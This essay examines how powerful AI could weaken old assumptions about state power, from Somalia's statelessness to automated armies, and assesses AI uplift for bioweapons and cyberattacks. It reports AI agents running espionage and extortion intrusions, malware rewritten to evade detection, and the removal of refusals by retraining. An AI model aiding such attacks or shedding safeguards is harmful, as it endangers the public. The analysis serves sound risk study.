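
| Indicator | 1985–90 | 2000–05 | Leeson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (dollars, adjusted for prices) | 836 | 600 | Unclear |
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 | Better |
| One-year-olds immunised against measles | 30% | 40% | Better |
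| One-year-olds immunised against tuberculosis | 31% | 50% | Better |
| Physicians per 100,000 people | 3.4 | 4 | Better |
| Babies with low birth weight | 16% | 0.3% | Better |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 | Better |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 | Better |
| Access to water | 29% | 29% | Same |
| Access to sanitation | 18% | 26% | Better |
| Access to a health facility | 28% | 54.8% | Better |
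| Living on less than a dollar a day | 60% | 43.2% | Better |
| Radios per 1,000 people | 4.0 | 98.5 | Better |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 | Better |
| Televisions per 1,000 people | 1.2 | 3.7 | Better |
| Measles deaths | 8,000 | 5,598 | Better |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19.2% | Worse |
| School enrolment | 12.9% | 7.5% | Worse |

Leeson counts 14 improvements and two declines. He discounts the fall in income because foreign aid, arms production and false reporting by state factories had inflated the earlier figure. He blames the decline in schooling on the loss of aid.

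Some of the numbers are hard to believe, such as a low-birth-weight rate of 0.3%, which would be far below that of any rich country. In *Somalia after state collapse*, Benjamin Powell, Ryan Ford and Alex Nowrasteh also find that Somalia improved relative to other African countries, but they warn readers to treat all such data "with extreme caution".

Leeson also compared Somalia with its neighbours to check whether it would have improved anyway. Somalia's clearest lead was in telephones, and it also did better than Kenya and Djibouti on life expectancy and infant deaths. But Ethiopia, which had a government, cut infant deaths by 28.5% against Somalia's 24.4%, raised life expectancy by 9% against 5.4%, and expanded sanitation much faster.

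The choice of years matters more than any of this. Leeson openly leaves out 1991 and 1992, when civil war and drought killed 300,000 people, a toll that *The prolonged devastation of climate change on public health in Somalia* also gives. Somalia had roughly eight million people, so even spread over the 15 years to 2005, those deaths come to 250 per 100,000 a year. The improvement in infant mortality saved some 13,000 babies a year, based on about 350,000 annual births. At that rate, it would take 23 years to save as many people as died in the collapse, even if statelessness caused all of the improvement. But Barre's forces had killed at least 50,000 civilians in the north in the late 1980s, and Leeson argues that Barre had created the clan hatreds behind the later fighting.

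Leeson's data also stop before the Somali famine of 2010–12, which killed around 256,000 people according to a UN-commissioned study cited in *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024*. Somalia then had a weak, internationally backed government at war with Islamist rebels, so the deaths can't be attributed to anarchy alone.

Part of Somalia also had a government. Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence in 1991. Leeson thinks it barely counts as a state because it collected little tax and relied mostly on customary law. But Eubank (2010), in *Peace-Building without External Assistance*, calls it one of the most democratic governments in eastern Africa and argues that going without foreign aid helped make it accountable. In Leeson's figures, 45% of people in Somaliland had access to water, against 29% in Somalia as a whole, though more mothers died in childbirth. Some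 of the gains he credits to anarchy may therefore have come from a small government that its people could hold to account.

His conclusion is narrower than his title. He thinks Somalis were better off with no government than with Barre's, which is believable for the years he compares, but that a limited government might well serve them better than none.

### Is the harm of anarchy only conjecture?

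The economist Robert Higgs goes much further in *If Men Were Angels* (2007). He accepts that life without a state would be bad, but argues that life under one is worse, because the most vicious people tend to capture the state and then have its weapons. He cites Rummel's figure of 262 million dead. He argues that the harms of states are certain, while those of anarchy are "almost entirely conjectural" and private threats are "relatively petty", and concludes that those who want a state bear the burden of proof.

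A total is misleading here, because nearly everyone in the twentieth century lived under a government. If 99 districts with governments each lose 72 people a year, and one stateless district with the same population as each of them loses 500, the governed districts account for 93% of the deaths, although each is about seven times safer than the stateless one.

The totals also leave out the killings that states prevent. Higgs denies that they prevent many, and in the Libertarian Institute's *If Men Were Angels* (2017), a fuller reprint, he points to about 16,000 murders in the United States in 2004, or between five and six per 100,000 people. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that the annual rate in medieval England was above 20, compared with about one in the twentieth century. Courts and police account for only part of that fall, since habits and medicine changed too. But even if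 governments everywhere had prevented 20 murders per 100,000 people a year, they would have saved 48 million lives between 1900 and 1987, far fewer than Rummel says they took.

Defenders of the state therefore need to show that anarchy is much more violent than medieval England. Rummel's original figures put murder by governments and deaths in battle at 88 per 100,000 people a year, and present-day homicide adds about six. A world with states is less deadly if a world without them would lose more than 94. Pinker's average is well above that, and his critics would have to cut it by more than four fifths to reverse the result. Somalia's 250 is also above it, although drought caused some of those deaths. Neither figure is a reliable guide to a modern society that gave up its government peacefully, because nobody has observed one. Higgs is right that this case is conjectural, but his prediction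 that such a society would grow more orderly over time is equally conjectural.

Even if Higgs were right about the average state, people can often choose a better one. The gap between the Khmer Rouge and an ordinary democracy is far larger than any plausible gap between the average state and no state. Rummel drew a different lesson from the same deaths, that citizens should limit and divide power.

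### When small groups gain new powers

Mises Wire's *We're Freaking Doomed without Freedom from State Rule* applies Higgs's argument to AI. It concludes that AI could be one of history's great liberating tools if it stays spread among competing users and firms, and the most efficient instrument of tyranny if it merges with the state. It assumes that private threats will stay small.

Private killers have killed relatively few people, mainly because they lacked the means. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained chemists, killed 13 with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The history of terrorism is useful for estimating how many people want to commit mass murder, but of little use for estimating how many they would kill with better weapons.

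Private killers would have to become far more powerful to match governments in their worst century. At Rummel's original estimate of the rate of government killing, governments would kill about 5.8 million of today's just over eight billion people each year. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, so private groups would have to release something equally deadly every two and a half years to match that rate.

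A single such attack would still be among the worst crimes in history, and past experience can't rule one out. No terrorist attack killed 10,000 people in the 47 years of data, but by a standard statistical rule, the yearly chance of one could still be up to about 6%, even if weapons and attackers stay the same.

Past killing by governments is also an uncertain guide. Rummel thought that governments with divided power rarely murder their own citizens because rival agencies, parties and journalists obstruct them and someone usually leaks the plan. If he was right, the safety of democracies has depended on governments needing many people to carry out mass killing.

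## Which old assumptions does powerful AI weaken?

Earlier writers on government could mostly take for granted that rulers need many willing helpers, that people are roughly equal in their power to harm one another, that citizens can withhold their labour and taxes, and that the state is stronger than any of its subjects. Powerful AI could weaken all four assumptions. Some of these changes make anarchy more frightening, and others tyranny.

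### Rough equality

Hobbes argued that people's equality makes everyone dangerous, so nobody is safe without a ruler. But equality also prevents anyone from ruling by personal strength. In *Of the Original Contract* (1752), Hume thought that because people are nearly equal in bodily strength, and even in mental powers until education develops them, only their own consent could have first brought them under anyone's authority.

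AI could make individuals more dangerous. The economist Samuel Hammond says in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that Hobbes's case for a strong ruler rests on a negative externality, the harm that one person's actions do to others. Technology that lets each person do more also gives people more ways to hurt one another. Where that harm is great, Hammond expects either civil conflict or harsh enforcement.

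AI could also protect a few people from everyone else. Even a strong man has always had to sleep, and others could bribe his guards. If machines guard him reliably, he can threaten people who cannot threaten him, and Hume's reason for thinking authority began with consent no longer applies.

Which effect is larger depends on who has the technology. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, take an ancient example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. When smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm much of the population, massed infantry replaced the elite, and power and wealth became more equal.

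AI has some features of both bronze and iron. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that if leading models stay expensive to build, a few companies will gain great political power. He thought cheap AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. But anyone who downloads such a model still needs computers to run it, and a company that can run a million copies has far more power than a hobbyist who can run one. The models may spread like iron while large computing centres stay as scarce as bronze. In that case private people become more dangerous to one another, as Hobbes feared, and the owners of the computing centres become harder to resist, as Locke feared.

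### Willing helpers

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since the governed always have more force. He concluded that government rests on opinion. People obey because they think the government benefits them, think the ruler has a right to power, or respect existing rights to property. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, by their opinion.

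Hume argues that fear alone could not keep a tyrant in power. One man's strength doesn't reach far, so people fear a tyrant only because they expect others to carry out his orders. An army of machines would invalidate this step of the argument, because its owner could hurt people at a distance even if everyone in the country thought he had no right to rule.

Selectorate theory turns Hume's point into a model. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson describe two groups that matter in every political system. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) sets out the contest that follows. The leader and a challenger each offer a mixture of public goods, which benefit everyone, and private rewards, which go only to their own coalition.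 If any member of the leader's coalition prefers the challenger's offer, the leader falls. Neither can promise more than the state's revenue, so

cost of public goods + (size of coalition × private reward per member) ≤ revenue.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. Split among a coalition of 1,000 people, that is $1 million each, and few of them would swap it for better hospitals. Split among five million, it is only $200 each, so the ruler does better to spend the money on hospitals and courts if each supporter values them at more than that. For this reason, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* links larger winning coalitions to more effective public policy.

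AI could reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler who needs 100,000 soldiers, police and officials can pay each of them $10,000 from a budget of $1 billion. If machines replace 99% of them, the ruler can pay each remaining supporter $1 million from the same budget, and has less reason to provide anything for the rest of the country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, because even dictators now depend on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them.

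The coalition a ruler depends on would probably not shrink to nothing. People would still have to supply the chips, repair the data centres and update the software, and a few of them might be able to turn the whole army against the ruler. Egypt's mamluks did much the same in 1250, when they killed the sultan and took the country. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because the technology crosses borders easily and any state can be hacked. An enemy might take over 100,000 drones overnight if they run the same software, which it couldn't do with 100,000 soldiers. But these threats would make a ruler fear engineers and foreign hackers, and would still give him little reason to please ordinary people such as farmers and teachers.

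Developers could also train AI models to refuse unlawful orders. This would restore something like the check that human soldiers provide when they refuse such orders, even if a ruler's army were automated. But it works only if the ruler can't retrain the model or replace it with a more obedient one, and anyone who has a model's parameters can try to train its refusals away.

Even a ruler who still needs public approval may find it easier to get. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that must win a majority for its policies but can't foresee which policies it will want later, so its best strategy is to keep the public almost evenly divided. If 52% support a policy, reversing the majority means changing three minds in every 100, but if 90% support it, the elite must change 41. In the model, a single elite divides the public faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper. With two competing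 elites, cheaper persuasion can push opinion towards consensus or division, depending on which side has the majority. This result is mathematical, and nobody has shown that real elites behave this way, but it suggests that Hume's "opinion" restrains rulers less when they can shape it cheaply.

Powerful AI makes rulers less dependent on willing helpers, which mostly strengthens the case for fearing tyranny. It adds little to Hobbes's case for a strong state, except that a government could more easily keep order if its police deserted.

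### Labour and taxes

Citizens who can't fight their government can still stop working for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why states serve their people. People make explicit demands, for example by voting, and states depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than the votes. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even tax collection relies on most people paying without resistance.

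Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue. A rentier state needs less from its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the rich loyal. Wages have made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century. If AI does most of the work, the state can tax AI profits instead of wages and has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that economists have studied in countries rich in oil or minerals.

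This example, again with invented figures, shows how a strike loses its force. A government collects $120 billion a year, and 80% of that depends on people working. A general strike costs the government $8 billion a month, so it would rather grant a $5 billion demand than endure a month-long strike. If only 10% of revenue depends on people working, the strike costs $1 billion a month. The strikers would then have to hold out for more than five months before giving in was cheaper for the government, and few families have enough savings to do that.

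Carvalho expects the same change to make income tax revenue collapse just as the unemployed need more support. He imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so there are few transactions left to tax. The government would then have to bargain with the AI companies for revenue, which would give them a say in how it spends the money. This forecast is about as bad for ordinary citizens as the one from Kulveit and colleagues, in which the state no longer needs its people, but here a few companies would have power over the state.

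A state's economic dependence on people has never been enough to protect them, as the famine in Bengal showed. States also don't always neglect people they don't depend on. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, and governments in rich democracies treat pensioners well although most of them no longer work. Defenders of the intelligence curse argument can answer that pensioners have working children who would object to their mistreatment, and that Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except oil revenue. Drago and Laine reject the view that the outcome is inevitable. They argue that cultures and institutions resist incentives for a long time, but that competition between states tends to overcome this resistance eventually.

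How fast citizens lose leverage depends largely on how soon machines can do physical work. Drago and Laine expect a shortage of capable robots to slow change in the physical economy, and Carvalho also describes AI as automating mental tasks first. Strikes by office workers may therefore lose their force years before strikes by dockers, nurses or power-line repairers. While those jobs still need people, citizens have some leverage to demand lasting protections. Protest may lose its force sooner than these strikes do. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped to quell it.

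If AI ends rulers' dependence on their subjects, Hobbes loses his main reassurance about absolute power and his opponents gain a stronger case.

### The strongest power in the country

For Hobbes, a state keeps the peace because no subject can defy it. Hammond expects AI to weaken that power where governments adapt slowly. He thinks governments took on tasks such as licensing and inspection because private people found it too costly to gather information and strike bargains themselves. AI lowers those costs, and private firms adopt it faster than governments do. Constitutional limits also restrict governments more than companies. If someone invented a nearly perfect lie detector, the US Constitution would let a suspect refuse it, but a shop or landlord could secretly use it on anyone who walked in.

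Hammond uses taxis to show how a government loses ground. In about five years, taxis fell from roughly 90% of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York to roughly 10%, and private apps with their own rating systems took over much of the regulation from a public commission. The later part of the series, also called *AI and Leviathan* (2023), extends this to the rest of government. In Hammond's scenario for the 2030s, tax audits collapse because AI accountants make everyone's affairs too complicated, and lawsuits written by AI overwhelm the courts, so people turn to private arbitration. Neighbourhoods buy their own drones and cameras. By the 2040s in this scenario, some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations, and some corporations are as powerful as today's nation-states. Slow governments either break up or shrink to a few core tasks.

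Hammond calls this informed speculation about what happens if the US government barely changes. The taxi example supports only part of his scenario. New York lost control of the taxi market for a while, but in 2018 it capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles, and the companies had to comply. Anthropic also complied when Washington restricted two of its models in June 2026. Governments can fall far behind on inspections and audits and still have the power to close a company down. The scenario is more plausible for countries whose governments already struggle to control their territory.

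If a state did lose that power, the result might look more like private rule than Hobbes's anarchy. Hammond expects cities to reincorporate as company towns with checkpoints and constant surveillance. He counts it as an advantage that private providers don't have to respect people's rights as governments do, and he points out that residents can always leave. But leaving helps little if the next town has the same rules and armed gangs control the land in between. A weak state would then expose people to the violence Hobbes feared and to private rulers with the kind of absolute power Locke warned against.

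### The narrow corridor

*The Narrow Corridor*, a 2019 book by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, offers a way to think about both dangers together. The corridor is the range in which state and society are each strong enough to check the other. Outside it, a state too strong for society becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one too weak to keep order or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan". Hammond contrasts Switzerland, where strong local governments sit inside a working federation, with Afghanistan, where mountains and clan loyalties kept the state weak and the Taliban gained support by offering order.

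Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, towards despotism or towards an absent state. A country could drift towards despotism because AI makes monitoring cheap, and many laws are tolerable only because officials don't enforce them fully. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through empty junctions, as it had learned to do from human drivers. A police officer would usually let that pass, but a state with automated cameras could punish every case. A country could drift towards an absent state if private people get capable AI before their government does. They could hide their finances behind complicated structures, manipulate elections or organise an insurgency, and the public would lose faith in a government that couldn't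 stop them.

Bullock and colleagues trace these effects through three parts of government. First, AI could replace officials' judgement in individual decisions, which might make government fairer. The US tax agency's automated system audits many poor families because their returns are simple enough for it to check, and a more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI for a bad decision, and a flawed model used by many agencies would make the same mistake in all of them. Second, central software could replace agencies' front-line staff, leaving decisions to very few people unless someone deliberately designs it otherwise. Third, in elections and consultations, citizens might let a "digital twin", an AI trained on their views, speak or vote for them. This could give busy people more of a voice, or give more power to whoever trains the twins.

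Their remedies include technology that protects privacy, research into how AI models reach decisions, and agencies in which human officials supervise AI. They also propose large online consultations, local experiments, and rules that change with the technology. They admire Community Notes because anyone can inspect its code. This system on the social network X publishes users' corrections when people with different political views find them helpful.

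These proposals would help a government that wants to stay in the corridor. They offer less protection against a leader who wants to leave it, because that leader can dismiss the supervisors and ignore the consultations. Some of the proposals also conflict with each other. Strong encryption protects both dissidents and criminal gangs from the police. Bullock and colleagues accept that the state may need a legal way to break through it in defined circumstances, but someone must then decide when those circumstances apply.

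Citizens and courts can use AI too. A small newspaper could check every contract a ministry has signed, and a judge could search millions of files for evidence that an official lied. Only large organisations could once afford this kind of oversight, so AI might help the public more than it helps the state, which could already pay analysts. But the newspaper needs access to the contracts, and the judge needs police who will act on the ruling. Better evidence won't remove a ruler who has replaced those police with machines that obey him.

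A country could also leave the corridor on both sides at once, since a skilled gang might be able to shut down its power grid while its government no longer needed recruits, workers or taxpayers. Its citizens would then have reason both to want a stronger state, as Hobbes did, and to fear one, as Locke did. Hammond shares Amodei's worry about overreaction, and expects governments to be tempted to clamp down "in a totalitarian fashion" once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty.

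## How much harm could private users do?

Amodei argues that terrorists have so far lacked the means to kill on a government's scale because motive and ability rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose, so he is unlikely to want to do it. A disturbed loner who wants to kill thousands usually lacks the skill and discipline. There are rare exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs to strangers and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei fears that AI will remove this protection by giving the loner a virologist's skills.

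### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 Tokyo nerve-gas attack, had the motive and a good deal of money. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that they should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a group with about two dozen properties that spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

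The Aum Shinrikyo sect carried out biological attacks in 1990 and 1993, and as far as anyone knows they hurt nobody. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed healthy. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The sect's chemical attacks were deadlier. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) records seven deaths from nerve gas in the town of Matsumoto in 1994, and 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries in Tokyo the next year.

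The fullest study of these programmes is Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which drew on interviews with members of the sect, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, says in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Researchers call this tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up through practice and can't easily write down.

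It is hard to say whether a good AI adviser would have changed the result. Bleek thinks Aum failed for several reasons, and that other obstacles would have stopped it if it had overcome the first, so a single piece of good advice would not have been enough. But Amodei worries about an AI that works like technical support, helping a person through each problem over weeks or months. Aum kept trying after every failure, so it would have been well placed to use that kind of help.

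The Tokyo attack also led to some poor forecasts. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior American politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. None came in the next 25 years. The forecasters may have focused too much on how many people wanted such weapons and too little on how hard they are to make.

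### Beginners in a laboratory

Uplift is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools. The best measurement of uplift in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resemble the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

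Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains this difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at nearly every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their chances.

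Participants with AI thought less of it as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which fits Danzig's point about hands-on skill.

The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. On the other hand, a real attempt would be harder, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and split it into separate tasks.

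The trial ended in August 2025, before Anthropic's Mythos models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol existed, and people have since had more time to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their result is less alarming than Anthropic's own measurements from about the same time, which Amodei says showed AI perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range of estimates for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling.

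### The developers' thresholds

Developers test new models for dangerous skills, compare the results with thresholds they set themselves, and publish the results in documents called system cards. A model reaches CB-2, Anthropic's higher biological and chemical threshold, if a well-funded team could use it in place of the very rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5.1 model does not reach this threshold. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that this conclusion depends mostly on exercises with human testers, in which the models failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or reliable technical guidance. Such exercises are probably closer to real misuse than a written exam, but they are slow to repeat and depend on the opinions of a few people.

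Anthropic has also changed the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, though they might well have met the old one. There is a reasonable case for the change, since any AI that is very useful to biologists would significantly help a malicious one. Still, Anthropic writes the threshold, runs the tests and announces the result itself.

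WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research. But it says of its current models that "we cannot make that same assurance". The company now blocks a wide range of biology questions on its stronger models, although The Next Web reports that it loosened the biology safeguards on one public model this year.

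OpenAI sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, and a Critical one could help an expert create a dangerous new one. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution and without firm proof. In cybersecurity, High includes automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. These descriptions are no longer far-fetched after the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April 2026. Spies and criminals have already automated much of their work with weaker models.

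### Crime and espionage so far

The first well-documented case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) says that the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. People set the goals and controlled the final theft of data. In between, the AI explored the victims' networks and decided what to try next.

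A state directed GTG-1002, so it wasn't private misuse, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that criminals and lone individuals now work the same way. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, they stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and published some of it to force the company to pay. Anthropic says that even a year earlier, campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people.

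Guru and colleagues rated the risk from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), as one would expect if AI is replacing skill. These figures need some caution because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify, better detection may explain part of the rise, and Claude itself graded the attackers' skill.

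These attackers stole data and extorted money, and did not aim to kill large numbers of people. The biological cases are more ambiguous. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* cites five from Anthropic's report, all involving researchers whose work could have had peaceful or military uses. Anthropic banned their accounts. WDBO describes a request for help with a grant application for experiments that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Someone who applies for a grant is more likely to be a working scientist than a terrorist, so we can learn little from this case about Amodei's disturbed loner.

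### Why biology is harder to defend

Software companies can repair a flaw once and send the fix to every customer within hours. They can also search their own code with the same AI that attackers use, and can do so before attackers if a developer gives them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Amodei thinks defenders could therefore keep up with attackers in cybersecurity, or overtake them, if they invest enough.

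That condition may not hold everywhere. Many hospitals and small firms install security fixes late or run equipment that nobody can update. Attackers are also getting faster. Anthropic describes a Russian-linked espionage group, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the code until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognise their tools, but changing those tools now takes attackers much less effort.

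A more basic problem for biological defence is that a carrier can infect others before anyone knows there has been an attack. Anthropic cites this spread beyond the first target as one reason it singles out biology. Vaccines arrive much later. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but Western regulators did not approve a Covid vaccine until December. AI that designed vaccines faster would have saved little of that time, because testing and manufacturing took most of it.

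Some defences work against diseases nobody has seen before. Amodei suggests early-warning systems, better protective equipment and devices that clean indoor air. Governments would have to fund them years before an attack that may never happen.

### How long withholding a model helps

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated four to nine months, so withholding a closed model only delays private users' access to similar capabilities. If a closed model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon appeared in January, an open-weight model could do the same by some time between May and October, and no developer could control how people used it.

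A delay of a few months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but much too short to fit air-cleaning equipment in every school and hospital. Withholding a model therefore helps most in cybersecurity, where defenders are already better placed, and least in biology. It still helps somewhat in biology, because fewer people have the capability during the delay.

It is already too late to keep models as capable as those in Hong's trial from the public. Even if open-weight models lag closed ones by nine months, the best open-weight models of late 2026 would match closed models from early that year, which are newer than any the participants used. The open-weight models may still be weaker in biology, though, especially if their developers left dangerous material out of the training data.

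Theft could also shorten the lag. WDBO reports that Anthropic discovered a covert campaign to copy one of its models' abilities into another model by collecting the first model's answers on an industrial scale. Theft can also get around lists of approved customers, because a criminal can use access stolen from a customer the developer has carefully checked. One of the ShinyHunters attackers stole a company's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

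Closed models also stay protected only as long as their developers pay for the safeguards. Amodei says Anthropic's biological filters add close to 5% to the cost of running some models, so a competitor can save money by leaving them out. He expects governments will eventually have to require such protections.

### Materials, practice and police

Sceptics argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle. An attacker must also obtain materials, learn to handle them and avoid the police, and a chatbot can't do those things for him. Aum's failures support this view, as does Hong's trial, in which the models of mid-2025 helped participants only a little. About four fifths of the participants came from science and engineering fields, so they resembled the people Amodei worries about, who have a technical education but no biology degree.

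Each of these barriers has gaps. Access to materials depends partly on whether companies that make DNA to order screen those orders, which American law did not require when Amodei wrote. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies filled an order containing part of the 1918 influenza virus. Anyone patient can practise, and nine of Hong's 153 beginners completed the central tasks in eight weeks, five of them without AI. Policing has failed before. When Aum's neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its attacks, the police collected samples but didn't test them until after the killings in Tokyo.

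AI could also make policing harder by reducing the number of people a plot needs. About a dozen senior members of Aum carried out its crimes, and any of them could have gone to the police. A terrorist who can ask an AI instead of recruiting a chemist has fewer accomplices who might report him, just as a ruler with an automated army needs the cooperation of fewer soldiers. He would still have to buy equipment, which gives the authorities some chance of noticing him.

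Amodei thinks the best objection is about motive, because the unskilled people who would gain most from AI may not have the patience for months of careful work. A disease could also infect the attacker, who couldn't control who else caught it. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people could carry one out, but he doesn't want to rely on this for long, because the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were patient and a single successful attack could kill millions.

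The sceptics have good evidence about beginners using 2025 models, but less about organised groups with money and some training. Such groups may gain more from AI because they can already do part of the work. Hong's trial didn't test them, and outsiders can only partly check the methods and data behind the developers' tests of them.

### If mass destruction became easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if these barriers disappeared. In his thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Szilard can't warn other scientists without spreading the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, people will try to guess why, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the government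 might confiscate all glass after a few cities are destroyed, and enforce the ban with informers, police raids and executions. In the pessimistic version, society breaks up into factions that fight each other with nuclear weapons. Bostrom considers it luck that real nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to produce.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

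- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No world authority can reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

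Easy nuclear weapons illustrate one kind of black ball, in which too many people can cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would do so and could not be deterred. The more destructive the weapon, the fewer of them need to succeed. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but a single group could kill billions if the same effort produced a deadly enough disease. He also describes black balls that need no murderous individuals, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, widespread behaviour like pollution that is harmful only in total, and an experiment that goes wrong.

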